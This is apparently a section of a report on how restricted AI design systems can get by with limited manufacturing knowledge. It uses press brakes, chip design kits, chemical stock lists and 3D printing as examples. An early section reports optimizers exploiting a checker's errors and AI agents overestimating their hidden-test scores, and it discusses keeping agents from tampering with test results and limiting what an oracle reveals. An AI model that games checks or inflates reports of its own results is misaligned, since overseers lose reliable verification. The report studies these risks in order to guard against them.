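A pass/fail verdict is least useful when a design has several faults. With a cutoff of 0.5, Deylami and colleagues' network would have rejected the first four versions of the block, although the fourth had only one fault left. Four rejections alone wouldn't have shown that the design was improving.

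If one bracket in a thousand is buildable, a system that tries brackets at random needs a thousand attempts on average to find one. With three simulations in each 2.5-hour round, that would take about 35 days. A system that applies physics would start with much better designs, and it could use quick rule checks to eliminate most bad ones before running a simulation.

### Designs that exploit the checker's errors

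For blocks with both a hole and a pocket, the network accepted 93% of the manufacturable designs and 14% of the unmanufacturable ones. In the test data, where about half the designs were manufacturable, 87% of the accepted designs were manufacturable. If only one design in ten were manufacturable, the network would accept 9.3 manufacturable designs and 12.6 unmanufacturable ones out of every hundred, so most of the accepted designs would be unmanufacturable.

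Optimization can make this worse. Thinner walls save weight, so a system searching for the lightest design that passes will tend to find cases where the checker wrongly accepts a wall that is too thin. Kumar and Garrabrant had the same concern about systems that optimize against human auditors.

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect on long engineering tasks in which AI agents could test their work on some cases but not on others. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, the agents scored an average of 18 points lower on the hidden cases. Some of this gap may come from solutions fitted too closely to the visible cases, without any error in the checker. The agents also overestimated their hidden-case scores by an average of 21 points.

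In one of these tasks, agents design an electric aircraft using a parts catalog, a limited budget of measurements and a few practice flights, but they can't run the simulator that grades the finished design. Only one of 112 attempts reached the task's estimate of the best achievable result. A developer of a design system could similarly keep a second checker, preferably a machinist, out of the process until the design is finished. *Physics-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system that lets its AI agents read physics test results but not change them. This prevents tampering, but a bad design could still pass by mistake.

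### Converting an ideal design to stock parts

A developer can also leave the choice of catalog parts to a final stage. The system designs an ideal bracket, and separate software replaces the computed sizes with stock ones. If nobody sends the result back to the system, this stage leaks nothing about the catalog.

Such software already exists for some parts. *Automating Capacitor Part Selection with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) describes a method that can choose capacitors from several hundred available parts in under 10 milliseconds. *Advantages in Using a Stock Spring Selection Tool* (2022) presents a program that suggests a stock spring based on a designer's requirements. Its developers tested the program for a year with a spring manufacturer. Choosing many components at once is harder. According to *Monotone Subsystem Decomposition for Efficient Multi-Objective Robot Design* (2025),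 selecting a robot's components is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

Late conversion can also spoil a good design. The flange's computed thickness is 2.31 mm, but only 2 and 3 mm sheet is in stock. Software that just rounds up to 3 mm adds 30% to the flange's weight, while software that can also widen the flange adds only 15%.

When a design has many linked sizes, rounding each one separately can break other requirements. *Multi-scale Deterministic Optimisation of Blended Composite Structures* (2021) warns of this when a wing's computed thicknesses are converted to whole layers of composite material. A study of meal planning, *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity* (2026), compared rounding with choosing all the whole servings together on 270 problems. Choosing them together gave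 a better result in 66% of the problems and was never worse. For instance, if the ideal is 2.3 servings of one food and 1.7 of another, rounding gives two of each, but three and one may fit the nutritional targets better. The percentage may differ for mechanical parts, but they have the same problem whenever a change in one size can compensate for a change in another.

The conversion software therefore needs to know how the sizes affect each other. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), a language model writes the mathematical constraints that connect the components' properties, and a separate solver chooses components from catalogs. A restricted design system could do the same for the bracket by giving the conversion software the stress formula as well as the 2.31 mm result. Somebody should still recheck the finished design, as *Design-Informed Generative Modelling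 using Structural Optimization* did after replacing computed frame members with commercial sections.

### Limiting what the oracle gives away

One remedy is to make the answers coarser. Cui and colleagues did something similar to hide the dimensions of their original parts. They gave each overall dimension only as a range between neighboring powers of two, so a length of 0.3 m was listed as between 0.25 and 0.5 m. They also rounded up the limits on stress, displacement and mass to two significant digits.

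An oracle could round its minimum flange lengths up to the next 5 mm. A true limit of 10.6 mm would become 15 mm, and no number of queries would reveal anything more precise. Only five rounded values are possible from 5 to 25 mm, so the system could learn at most 2.3 bits about each limit. But the oracle would reject a 12 mm lip that the shop could bend. Replacing exact prices with bands such as "low", "medium" and "high" reduces the information in each reply but still lets the system search for the edges of the bands.

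A query limit works only if it covers all the orders whose records the system keeps. Ten yes-or-no answers per order reveal at most ten bits, but a system that keeps its records through a hundred orders could collect a thousand. The limit also has to cover how much information each reply contains. The 14 simulations in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* return detailed results, which contain far more than 14 bits.

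A developer who needs an oracle during training could use a different shop for each order, or invent shops with random die widths. The system would then have no single limit to memorize, though it would probably learn to draw flanges long enough for most shops. If each order included the die width, the system could learn to use that number instead.

The oracle could also pool suppliers and accept a design if any of them can make it. For the three fabricators compared earlier, a pooled oracle would accept any 2.5 mm aluminum flange from 9.4 mm up. This would give the designer more freedom without revealing which company has the lowest minimum. Pooling wouldn't hide the M6 thread, because all the shops use it, but a thread size reveals much less about any particular organization than a list of its tools and prices.

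## Chip design rules and chemical catalogs as examples of separation

A producer can hide its numbers behind an oracle, or it can put them in a file and give the file to every designer. Chip factories have given designers such files for decades. Chemists' planning software likewise reads the available chemicals from a list that the user can replace. Designers in both fields have had time to learn how much knowledge of supply a file can hold and how much work it takes to move a design from one file to another.

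### Layout rules measured in lambda

A chip is a stack of patterned layers of silicon, insulator and metal. The designer draws each layer as a set of flat shapes, called a layout, and the factory transfers the patterns to a silicon wafer one layer at a time. Lines never come out exactly as wide as drawn, and each layer is slightly misaligned with the one below. Factories therefore set layout rules, such as a minimum width for wires and a minimum gap between them. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Process Design Kit*, early chip companies made the chips they designed, so their designers only had to know their own factory.

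In 1977 Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox, began looking for the simplest possible set of layout rules. *VLSI design movement* (2024) quotes Conway's recollection of realizing that the rules should be ratios of lengths instead of absolute lengths. Every dimension is then a multiple of one unit, lambda, and each factory has its own value of lambda in micrometers. Conway and Carver Mead published the method in a 1980 textbook.

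Lyon (1981), in *Simplified Design Rules for VLSI Layouts*, explains where the multiples of lambda come from. Lambda is the largest error a designer should expect in either the width of a line or the position of one layer relative to another. In the worst case, these errors combine to move two edges by 2 lambda relative to each other. Lyon derives most of the rules from the principles that a shift of less than 2 lambda should not obviously destroy the circuit and that a shift of less than 1 lambda should not make it work significantly worse.

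A transistor forms where a strip of polysilicon, which acts as the switch, crosses a strip of silicon that carries the current. If the polysilicon stopped short of the silicon's far edge, current would flow around its end and the transistor could not turn off. That would destroy the circuit, so the polysilicon has to extend 2 lambda past the edge. A contact hole that lies partly off its wire only makes a poorer connection, so the wire needs a margin of 1 lambda around the hole.

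The multiples of lambda in chip design rules mostly come from the ways a circuit can fail, while the size of lambda comes from a factory's precision. A press brake's minimum flange has the same form. It is 0.71 times the die width, where only the die width varies from shop to shop.

Lyon calls the rules "fab-line independent", meaning they don't depend on any one factory's production line. A designer could send a layout to a service that arranged the masks, wafers and packaging. Lyon reports that people with no connection to a semiconductor company were already designing chips this way.

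MOSIS, a service that combines many customers' designs on shared wafers, still used lambda rules two decades later. According to MOSIS (2002), a designer could often submit the same layout for a different factory or a smaller feature size, and MOSIS would convert it. The lambda values in the table come from one version of the MOSIS rules.

| Factory and process | Lambda | Size of a block drawn 100 lambda wide |
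|---|---|---|
| AMI, 0.5 µm | 0.30 µm | 30 µm |
| Agilent/HP, 0.5 µm | 0.30 µm | 30 µm |
| TSMC, 0.35 µm | 0.20 µm | 20 µm |
| TSMC, 0.25 µm | 0.15 µm | 15 µm |
| TSMC, 0.18 µm | 0.10 µm | 10 µm |

Some dimensions didn't scale with lambda. The metal pads that connect a chip to its package typically had to be at least 100 µm wide, because someone had to attach a wire to them. Lyon also warned that analog circuits, which work with continuously varying signals, needed stricter rules and more data, and that getting the data often required a factory's cooperation.

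### What portability cost in area

Lambda rules assume that all of a factory's minimum dimensions shrink in proportion. Some shrank more slowly than others, and the slowest ones kept lambda large for the whole layout. MOSIS revised its rules twice for this reason. Under the original rules, polysilicon lines in AMI's 0.5 µm process had to be at least 2 lambda wide and 2 lambda apart, with a lambda of 0.35 µm. The first revision increased the gap to 3 lambda but reduced lambda to 0.30 µm. The minimum width fell from 0.70 to 0.60 µm, but the minimum gap grew from 0.70 to 0.90 µm. An older layout with gaps of 2 lambda would have broken the new rule.

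*CMOS Layout* (2002), a set of slides from an MIT course, compares the spacing of two neighboring metal wires with contacts under two kinds of design rules. Under lambda rules, the distance between the centers of the wires is 7 lambda: 1 for half a contact, 1 for a margin, 3 for a gap, 1 for another margin and 1 for another half contact. That is 3.5 µm when lambda is 0.5 µm, although the slides give a total of 4 µm, which doesn't match the lengths they list. Under rules written in micrometers for a particular process, the same distance is 2.75 µm. The spacing under the portable lambda rules is therefore 27% wider, and a circuit with the same excess in both directions would take up 62% more area.

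Most industrial designers therefore used rules in micrometers, according to the slides. By the time a successful product had to move to a newer process, it was usually due for a redesign anyway. MOSIS also suggested using a factory's own rules for very large production runs, where the area saved on every chip could justify the extra design work. Portability mattered more to people who wanted a few chips or didn't yet know which factory would make them.

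### Process design kits

Today a factory gives its customers a process design kit, which contains its rule files and component models. According to Semiconductor Engineering, the first kits combined layout rules with electrical models of the factory's transistors, and factories later added data on the unwanted electrical effects of wiring, the timing of ready-made logic blocks, patterns that print badly, and faults that appear only after years of use.

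*Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026) describes the kit as a stable boundary that lets a company design chips without controlling a factory. The boundary also protects the factory, because designers learn how a transistor behaves but not how to make it. For chips that use light, *Accelerating Photonic Integrated Circuit Design* (2025) notes that a kit can include the essential properties of a process without revealing the factory's intellectual property.

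A modern kit fits only one process, because much of it consists of measurements and choices that can't be rescaled by changing a single unit. *CLIPGen* (2026), which designs links between chips, gives an example from TSMC's 16 nm process. A transistor in this process consists of upright silicon fins, and the designer can only choose a whole number of them. For *n* fins, the program's example formula gives a width of 0.01 + 0.048(*n* − 1) µm. A designer who wants 0.08 µm has to choose 0.058 or 0.106 µm, much as the bracket's designer has to choose from the sheet thicknesses in stock. CLIPGen keeps such details in a separate configuration file for each process, so its general formulas stay the same when a different factory is used.

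### The limit on printed lines

Factories print the patterns with light, and the narrowest lines they can print side by side have a width of

*w* = *k*₁·*λ*/NA.

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light and has nothing to do with Conway's unit. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the machine's optics can collect. For light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, the values used in many of the most advanced factories, the width depends on *k*₁ as follows:

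- *k*₁ = 0.25 gives 0.25 × 13.5/0.33 ≈ 10.2 nm
- *k*₁ = 0.4 gives 0.4 × 13.5/0.33 ≈ 16.4 nm

The lower value is a physical limit. Lines that repeat at a distance *p* split the light into separate beams, and the sines of the angles of neighboring beams differ by *λ*/*p*. Forming an image of the lines requires at least two beams, and the optics can collect only beams whose angles have sines between −NA and NA, so *p* must be at least *λ*/(2NA). Each line is half as wide as the repeat distance, so a single exposure cannot print lines of this kind narrower than *λ*/(4NA).

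How close a factory gets to 0.25 depends on its skill with masks, light-sensitive coatings and correction software, and on how many defects it will accept. The wavelength and the aperture are physical quantities, but their values at a given factory depend on which machine it bought.

Suppose two factories own the same machine, but one works at a *k*₁ of 0.3 and the other at 0.4. A layout that both could print without changes would need lines a third wider than the better factory requires. Where line width determines circuit size, the circuit would take up 78% more area.

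A factory can print a pattern too dense for a single exposure by dividing it between two masks. Semiconductor Engineering notes that this method, which arrived with the 20 nm generation, required new checks on whether a layout can be divided. If three shapes are all too close to one another, two of them have to share a mask and will not print properly. A designer can't handle this rule by adjusting lambda for each factory, because the rule exists only where the factory uses two masks.

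### Moving a circuit to another kit

Digital designs move between kits fairly easily, because engineers describe what the circuit should do and software generates a new layout for each process. *HighTide* (2026) describes AI agents that move a collection of test designs this way. The agents use scaling ratios to estimate the starting clock speed and chip area for the new process, then adapt the memory blocks and power supply, and only the description of the logic has to stay the same.

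Analog circuits are harder to move because their performance depends on the exact sizes of the transistors. *AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) contains 54 tasks in which a working circuit for a 0.18 µm process has to move to SKY130, a freely available kit. A baseline that replaced every transistor with one of the same size from the new kit passed only two tasks. Even among the ten tasks where the supply voltage didn't change and the requirements were close to the original circuit's performance, it passed only one.

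AI models did better, though mainly on simple circuits. At the original voltage, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, met the requirements in 93% of its answers for simple circuits and in at most 22% for more complex ones. When models could see simulation results and try up to three times, the two strongest solved just over half of the solvable tasks.

Noori Zadeh and Elamien (2026) tried to make the separation explicit in *Analog-DB*, a database that stores each circuit as a list of connections with named sizes and keeps the numbers for each kit in a separate file. For voltage regulators, they tested 23 combinations of a circuit and a kit with imported sizes, and 17 failed. After an AI agent recalculated the sizes under supervision, all 23 met their own specifications in simulation, though only ten met a common standard for regulators. Noori Zadeh and Elamien explain that an imported size "encodes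 one technology's assumptions".

One of these regulators also had a connection fault, an internal wire with nothing to set its voltage. The first kit's transistor models hid the fault, but the second kit's models exposed it because they had no leakage current. The list of connections was supposed to be independent of any process, but no one had noticed that the circuit depended on a detail of the first kit.

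A kit shapes finished layouts even more. *ReLay* (Chu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) converted layouts drawn by people into programs that name the kit in a single line. Changing that line redraws each transistor under the new rules. Software then moves the shapes only as far as those rules require, keeping their order from left to right and top to bottom. The result takes up nearly the same area as the original. When Chu and colleagues instead enlarged the layouts until they were legal, each side became two to three times as long, so the area became four to nine times as large. This overstates the extra area that lambda rules require, because the scaling factor had to be a whole number and the layouts came from kits with their own rules.

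Most of the 245 layouts in the main test were successfully moved to another process. The failures involved components that are drawn differently in each design kit, or rules that the original process didn't have. In a smaller test, the new layouts changed the circuits' performance by a median of 3.9%, much less than switching processes did.

### Planning a synthesis from a stock list

Chemists face a similar problem when they design a molecule and then have to make it from chemicals they can get. Computer-aided synthesis planning works backward from the molecule. For aspirin, the software might propose a reaction between salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. If both are on the list of available chemicals, called building blocks, the plan is finished. If salicylic acid is missing, the software looks for a way to make that too, and continues until every starting material is on the list or time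 runs out. A neural network trained on known reactions usually proposes the steps, so the list mainly determines where the search can stop.

The lists can contain tens of millions of entries. *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (2026) tests three planning programs with the same list of 23,081,629 building blocks, and *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (2026) uses one with 39,684,411 entries. For planning, an entry only has to identify a molecule, not who sells it.

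*Solvent* (2026) separates chemistry from supply even more clearly. A language model works out a complete route from its knowledge of chemistry, then submits it to an outside tool that checks the stock. If something is unavailable, the model revises the route and checks again. The model's instructions warn that the tool checks only availability, not whether the chemistry is correct.

In *Generate what you can make*, Hassen, Šícho and colleagues (2025) ran the same planning software with 17.4 million commercial building blocks and with the 5,955 in stock at a Leiden University laboratory. The software found complete routes for about 70% of drug-like molecules with the commercial list and about 60% with the laboratory's. The loss was around 12 percentage points on most test sets, even though the laboratory's list was nearly 3,000 times shorter. The shortest routes were two steps longer on average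 with the laboratory's list.

Longer routes yield less product and take a chemist more time. If each step converts 80% of the material into the desired product, two more steps leave only 64% as much. But most molecules that could be made with the long list could still be made with the short one, because the software could use reactions to make the building blocks the laboratory didn't have. *De novo generated combinatorial library design* (Johansson, Haghir Chehreghani and colleagues, 2023) found a related effect in simulations with random stocks of about 45,000 building blocks, where allowing even one reaction to make additional blocks could improve the designed sets of molecules.

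This is some of the best evidence against a strong version of premise 4, the claim that designs become unbuildable without institutional knowledge. Removing more than 99.9% of the catalog made the plans worse, but the software could usually still produce them. However, it still had an accurate list of what was in the laboratory, and without that list it couldn't have determined when to stop.

### A score that learns the laboratory's stock

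Synthesis planning can take minutes to hours per molecule, which is too slow for a program that must evaluate many thousands of designs. Hassen and colleagues therefore trained a small model to predict whether the planner would find a route using only the laboratory's stock. Training took only about 10,000 example molecules, so the laboratory can retrain the model within a day when its stock changes.

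They then trained a program to generate molecules that might block monoglyceride lipase, an enzyme that breaks down fats. A second model predicted whether each molecule would block the enzyme. When the program optimized only this prediction, very few of its molecules had a synthesis route, even with the commercial list. When it also optimized a score based on synthesis planning, 20,000 to 30,000 of 100,000 molecules had a route and were predicted to be active.

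The program needed some information about how molecules are made, but not necessarily this laboratory's stock list. A score trained with the commercial list led to about as many molecules that the laboratory could make as a score trained with its own list. The molecules were mostly different, though, and only 1,124 of those that looked active and had a route from the laboratory's stock appeared in both sets. When Hassen and colleagues grouped the molecules by structure, they found two clusters that matched the two scores, which suggests that the stock list affected the designs. This effect was weaker with a different set of training molecules. The small overlap alone is not strong evidence of an effect, because the program chooses from a vast number of possible molecules, and two runs with the same score might also share few of them.

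To test the method in the laboratory, the researchers narrowed about 20,000 candidates to 609 that were drug-like, fairly new and could be made from the stock in at most five steps. Experts then picked three with routes of one or two steps, and chemists made all three by the suggested routes. One halved the enzyme's activity at 1 µM, well below the usual limit of 10 µM for a promising compound. The other two needed about 100 µM. The test shows that the whole process can work, but three molecules with very short routes are weak evidence about the longer routes that a small stock often requires.

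### Replacing the file and replacing the designs

In both chip design and chemistry, developers can keep supply knowledge in a file and replace that file without retraining the system that works with circuits or reactions. They could therefore give a restricted design system a design kit or a stock list with each order, although an expert might recognize a factory from its kit even if the kit doesn't name it.

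The designs are harder to replace than the file. A planner can use a new stock list immediately, but the Leiden score takes up to a day to rebuild, and the molecule generator would need further training with the new score. Analog circuits need new transistor sizes for a new kit, and sometimes the circuit itself needs repair. A system trained only on layouts that engineers optimized for one kit could also learn patterns specific to that kit. Training on layouts from many kits, each paired with the file its designer used, would make this less likely.

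### Why the bracket has no design kit

Mechanical engineering has standard parts and tolerance grades, but a designer usually can't download a file that covers everything a given workshop can do. The chip industry's experience with moving parts suggests why. Semiconductor Engineering explains that factories making MEMS, microscopic mechanical devices built with chip-making methods, had nothing comparable to an ordinary process design kit. Each customer invents new shapes, and no factory can promise to make every possible shape. The customer and the factory have to work out together what is possible, and because the customer treats the design as a secret, the factory may not be able to use what it learned to help anyone else.

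A chip factory can measure a few types of transistor and let every customer use the results billions of times. A machine shop that cuts a new bracket has no such component to measure in advance. Whether the wall of a deep pocket vibrates depends on the rest of the part, the cutter and how the machinist clamps the block. A list of the shop's tools would help, but the designer would still need a simulation or a machinist's opinion.

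Sheet metal comes closer to having a design kit, because one bend is much like another. The bending tables that SendCutSend, Xometry and Protolabs publish are already parts of one. A complete file for the bracket would add the shop's stock, the clearance around its punches and the share of parts that crack at each bend radius. Shops would also have to use the same file format and measure flanges from the same point.

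## Additive manufacturing and other general-purpose fabrication

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, makes parts by adding material, usually layer by layer, from a digital file. It seems ideal for a restricted design system because one machine can make a huge range of shapes from one feedstock. A customer with such a machine doesn't need a mold, a press-brake die or a supplier of 2.5 mm sheet. The strongest version of this argument is that a designer only has to know about the printer.

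Rocket builders have already removed many parts this way. *NASA's Approach to Additive Manufacturing Certification* (Park and James) describes a rocket injector that took a year to make from 163 parts by traditional methods. The printed version had two parts, took four months and cost 70% less. A designer who merges 163 parts into two also has far fewer threads, seals and welds to specify.

Metal printing would also solve some of the first pump bracket's problems. A printer can make the deep, narrow pocket because no cutter has to reach the bottom, and it can make the hollow if the designer adds an opening to let the loose powder out. It can also form the 5.83 mm holes, but no screw on sale fits them.

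### From file to finished part

In laser powder-bed printing, a blade spreads a thin layer of metal powder over a plate and a laser melts one cross-section of the part into it. The plate then drops by one layer's thickness and the blade spreads more powder. A bracket 60 mm tall takes 1,000 layers of 60 µm each.

The bracket has to fit inside the printer. The EOS M290, a common industrial model, can build parts up to about 250 mm wide, 250 mm deep and 325 mm tall. The designer also has to choose which way up to print the bracket, because each layer needs something to rest on. If a surface leans at an angle *θ* from vertical and the layers have a thickness *h*, each layer sticks out past the one below by

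*d* = *h* tan *θ*.

When a surface overhangs at 45° from vertical, each 60 µm layer extends 60 µm past the layer below. At 80°, it extends 340 µm. A typical laser beam is a little over 80 µm wide, so at 80° the laser would have to make several passes over loose powder. The usual solution is to print supports under such surfaces. Somebody has to cut the supports off afterwards, so they can't go where no tool can reach.

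A wall can't be thinner than the track the laser melts in one pass. Print shops ask for walls several times thicker than that, because very thin ones warp or break. The laser's power and speed also have to suit the powder. Too little energy leaves unmelted gaps, and too much leaves bubbles of trapped vapor.

After printing, a technician removes the loose powder and puts the bracket in a furnace to relieve the stresses that built up as the printed metal cooled. For demanding uses, another company may squeeze the bracket in hot, high-pressure gas to close internal voids, a treatment called hot isostatic pressing. A machinist then cuts the bracket off the plate, removes the supports, and finishes the threads and the faces that must be flat. The designer has to leave extra metal on those faces. Finally, an inspector measures the bracket and looks for hidden flaws.

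The table separates what holds for every printer of this kind from what depends on particular equipment.

| Step | Process limit | Machine- or shop-specific fact |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the part | It must fit in the chamber | Size of the chamber |
| Overhangs | Each layer sticks out by *h* tan *θ* | Layer thickness, largest angle without supports |
| Walls | At least one melted track thick | Beam width, thinnest reliable wall |
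| Melting | Too little or too much energy leaves voids | Powder alloy, laser power, speed and spacing of passes |
| Removing powder and supports | Both need a way out | Smallest opening the shop can clear |
| Heat treatment | Time and temperature change the metal's structure | The furnace's size and cooling rate |
| Finishing and inspection | Tools and probes need access | Machining allowance, smallest flaw the inspector can detect |

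As with the press brake, a restricted design system could learn the relations from physics and receive the numbers with each order. A printer might measure some of the numbers itself. In *Online Measurement for Parameter Discovery in Fused Filament Fabrication* (2024), Read, Seppala and colleagues added sensors to the part of a plastic printer that melts and pushes out the material. They measured the pressure at various temperatures and flow rates and used the results to generate settings for that machine and plastic.

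### Six printers of the same model

In *Laser Powder Bed Fusion of Ti-6Al-4V*, Schur (2023) tested whether a designer could predict the properties of the finished metal from only the printer's model number and standard settings. Six organizations that each owned an EOS M290 printed the same six builds of test bars in a widely used titanium alloy, using powder from a single lot and following the same written procedures. Schur then pulled more than 1,600 of the bars until they broke.

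The table gives average results for bars printed lying flat. Yield strength is the stress at which the metal begins to deform permanently, and stretch is how much longer the bar was when it broke. The relevant industry standard requires a yield strength of at least 825 MPa and a stretch of at least 10%.

| Printer | Yield strength | Stretch at breaking | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,078 MPa | 10.7% | Own vacuum furnace |
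| 2 | 1,102 MPa | 9.3% | Shared argon furnace |
| 3 | 1,086 MPa | 11.0% | Own vacuum furnace |
| 4 | 1,111 MPa | 8.4% | Shared argon furnace |
| 5 | 1,123 MPa | 8.3% | Shared argon furnace |
| 6 | 1,118 MPa | 8.4% | Shared argon furnace |

The strongest metal was only 4% stronger than the weakest. The bracket's flange thickness depends on the square root of the strength, so a flange designed for the weakest metal would be 2% thicker than one designed for the strongest. A designer could use one value for all six machines.

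But four of the six printers missed the 10% requirement for stretch, and all four had used the same furnace. The third organization's furnace kept the metal above 705 °C for 4.6 hours, twice as long as the others, which probably explains why its bars were softer and stretched further. The first organization's furnace kept its bars hot for about as long as the shared furnace did. Schur suggests that the first organization's bars stretched further because they cooled faster at the end, or because of some difference in the printer. The shared procedures allowed both the faster and the slower cooling.

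The sixth printer had a different problem. Its upright bars contained an average of 59 pores larger than 0.125 mm, compared with averages of 7 to 12 for the other printers. It had run for more hours than any of the others and used older software. However, the second printer had run for nearly as long without this problem, and Schur couldn't identify the cause.

A single printer can also change over time. The third printer's flat bars were nearly 30 MPa stronger in the fourth and fifth builds than in the first three. The later bars went through the furnace in a separate batch, which may explain the difference. The laser may also have contributed, because its beam widened from 80.1 to 85.6 µm between two service visits, spreading the same power over 14% more area.

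These differences would hardly matter for a bracket that carries a steady load, but the pump shakes, and repeated loading can start cracks at pores. The tests in Schur's dissertation don't cover repeated loading. University of Washington (2025) lists fatigue and damage tolerance as later phases of the project.

On all six printers, flat bars stretched less than upright ones, an average of 9.1% compared with 11.8%. A design system could learn from physics and general test data that the direction of printing matters and turn the bracket accordingly, but it could not learn from the model number that one particular printer leaves five times as many large pores as the others. A description of one machine may therefore have to be quite long. *Large-scale interlaboratory study along the entire process chain*, by 32 research institutions, analyzed 69 properties of the powder, 15 settings for each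 print and 78 features of the finished parts.

### Who has to approve a printed part

Customers who can't tolerate a failure deal with this variation by controlling the people and equipment involved. NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (2021) has 115 requirements for printed parts. Each machine, identified by serial number, needs its own qualified process for every combination of powder, settings and treatment after printing. A companion standard on equipment and training, which NASA (2026) revalidated, compares this to how aerospace companies qualify welding.

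Much of the rest is about organizations and records. The powder's producer must run an approved quality system and certify when and where it made each lot. For all but the least critical parts, the responsible engineering organization has to write a production plan for NASA to approve, evaluate a trial part and hold a formal review. For the most critical parts, a NASA representative must attend the review. After the review, the producer can't rearrange the parts on the build plate without written permission.

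Some of these rules affect the shape of a part. NASA classifies parts partly by whether inspectors can examine every area, which gives designers a reason to avoid hidden passages. NASA also requires hot isostatic pressing for the more critical metal parts, but it may grant an exception when a part is too large for "currently available" facilities. Whether a large part must be pressed can therefore depend on which companies own a big enough press. A restricted design system could handle both rules if the order stated the press's dimensions and marked the areas an inspector must reach.

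Most of the records don't affect the design, though. If the same printer made two identical brackets and only one had the required records, NASA would accept only that one. Like the weight limit for European drones, these rules affect whether a customer can use the part more than whether anyone can make it, and a factory that needs a pump bracket can ignore them.

Under the standard, a manufacturer may also keep its printer's settings secret. The qualification record then gives only the settings file's name and its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A designer could know that the printer is using the approved settings without knowing what they are, which is useful for a developer who wants to withhold information.

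### The parts a printer has to buy

A printer also can't make every part of a typical machine, or of another printer. RepRap is an open-source printer for plastic parts that its inventor, Adrian Bowyer, designed to make as many of its own parts as possible. *The Self-replicating Rapid Prototyper* (Bowyer, 2006) describes it as a step toward a universal constructor, the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a general-purpose machine that can also build a copy of itself.

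In 2008, a RepRap printed the plastic parts for a second machine, which worked as well as the first once people had assembled it. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that the printed pieces made up 13% of the second machine's parts, or 48% if nuts, bolts and washers are excluded. Those fasteners were about 73% of the parts, and the remaining 14% or so were other purchases, such as motors, drive belts, steel rods and electronics.

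These percentages are a poor measure of independence because they count a washer and a motor equally. Jones and colleagues point out that builders could replace most of the fasteners with glue, which would raise the printed share considerably but make the machine harder to repair. Sells (2009) estimated in *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* that three new tool heads, for resin, conductive metal and flexible plastic, could raise the printed share, excluding fasteners, to 94%. The remaining 6% would include motors, cables and some of the electronics, which are among the hardest parts to make. RepRap has since given a figure of 70%, and expects later versions to make their own circuits but not the chips.

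The team chose 3 mm plastic filament as the feedstock because that is a common size for plastic welding rod. American suppliers sold 1/8-inch rod, which is 0.175 mm thicker, so the feed mechanism had to accept both. The frame used M8 rods and M5 screws, most of which a builder could buy at an ordinary hardware shop.

The choice of printing process depended partly on how companies behave. Jones and colleagues rejected lasers because they were expensive and a RepRap was unlikely to be able to make one. They rejected inkjet heads partly because manufacturers sell printers cheaply and make their money on the heads, sometimes adding chips that prevent refilling. Here a fact about institutions changed the design more clearly than in most of the earlier examples, which involved conventions such as screw sizes. A restricted system could still have made the same choice from a parts table that listed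 each head's price and noted that it couldn't be refilled.

### Computer-generated rocket engines

LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has software called Noyron that designs rocket engines for metal 3D printers. TCT Magazine describes Noyron as combining basic physics, engineering logic, manufacturing constraints and practical considerations. In *LEAP 71 Tests Two 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines in Weeks*, company co-founder Lin Kayser calls it an attempt to "comprehensively encode the process of engineering" in a model that works independently of humans.

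The company first tested one of these engines in June 2024. According to *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot Fire Test*, the German company AMCM printed it in a copper alloy on an EOS M290, the same printer model as in Schur's study, and the University of Sheffield processed it after printing. Edge Middle East's *Dubai's LEAP 71 revolutionises rocket engineering with AI and 3D printing* reports that the engine produced 5 kN of thrust, enough to lift about half a ton, and completed all its tests.

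Two methane engines followed, each with 20 kN of thrust. One had a conventional bell-shaped nozzle, and the other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that both engines went from specification to ignition in less than three weeks. Temperatures and pressures were within expected ranges, but startup and shutdown needed improvement. In March 2026, Aspire Space (2026) announced that the Shanghai company HBD had printed a 200 kN aerospike, one meter tall, in a single piece. Aspire planned to fire it later that year. Zawya's *LEAP 71 scales computational rocket engine development to meganewton-class thrust* describes plans for an engine ten times as powerful.

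The published descriptions mention manufacturing constraints only in general terms, so it's hard to tell how much Noyron contains about particular printers. Noyron must at least allow for their size, because a one-meter engine wouldn't fit in an M290. It also needs the properties of the printed alloy, and probably limits on wall thickness and overhangs. None of this requires information about suppliers or prices.

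The engines are good evidence that software can produce complicated, working hardware from physics and a modest set of manufacturing rules. They are weaker evidence for a restricted design system, because engineers who knew the industry well wrote the rules. Specialist companies also printed and finished the engines, and may have solved problems that the software didn't account for. A successful firing of one engine also falls short of a NASA-style qualification, which would require evidence that the next engine will work too.

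### A universal fabricator

Kumar and Garrabrant listed atomically precise manufacturing as a task that doesn't depend on humans. If a machine could assemble any stable object atom by atom, a designer would need to know what feedstock it accepts, how much energy it uses and what it can do, but nothing about other suppliers. The pump bracket could have 5.83 mm holes, because the machine would also make 5.83 mm screws to fit.

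This would greatly weaken premise 1 of the earlier argument, that buildable designs have to satisfy limits set by the production system. But it would not remove the limits that come from using a product alongside other things. The bracket would still have to fit a pump and a frame that somebody else made. If those have M6 holes, the bracket must too, unless the fabricator also replaces the pump and frame. A mechanic who lost one of the special screws would also need access to a fabricator. A drone for the European market would still have to meet the weight limit.

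It also isn't obvious what counts as feedstock. Jones and colleagues ask whether the raw material for a circuit board is a finished board, a blank one coated with copper, or separate copper, glass and epoxy. Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine left out most of manufacturing, because the machine sat in a stockroom with an unlimited supply of finished parts, picked them up at random and kept those that matched its instructions. Such a stockroom is effectively a parts catalog. A fabricator that starts from purified chemicals needs a much shorter catalog, but someone must first purify those chemicals.

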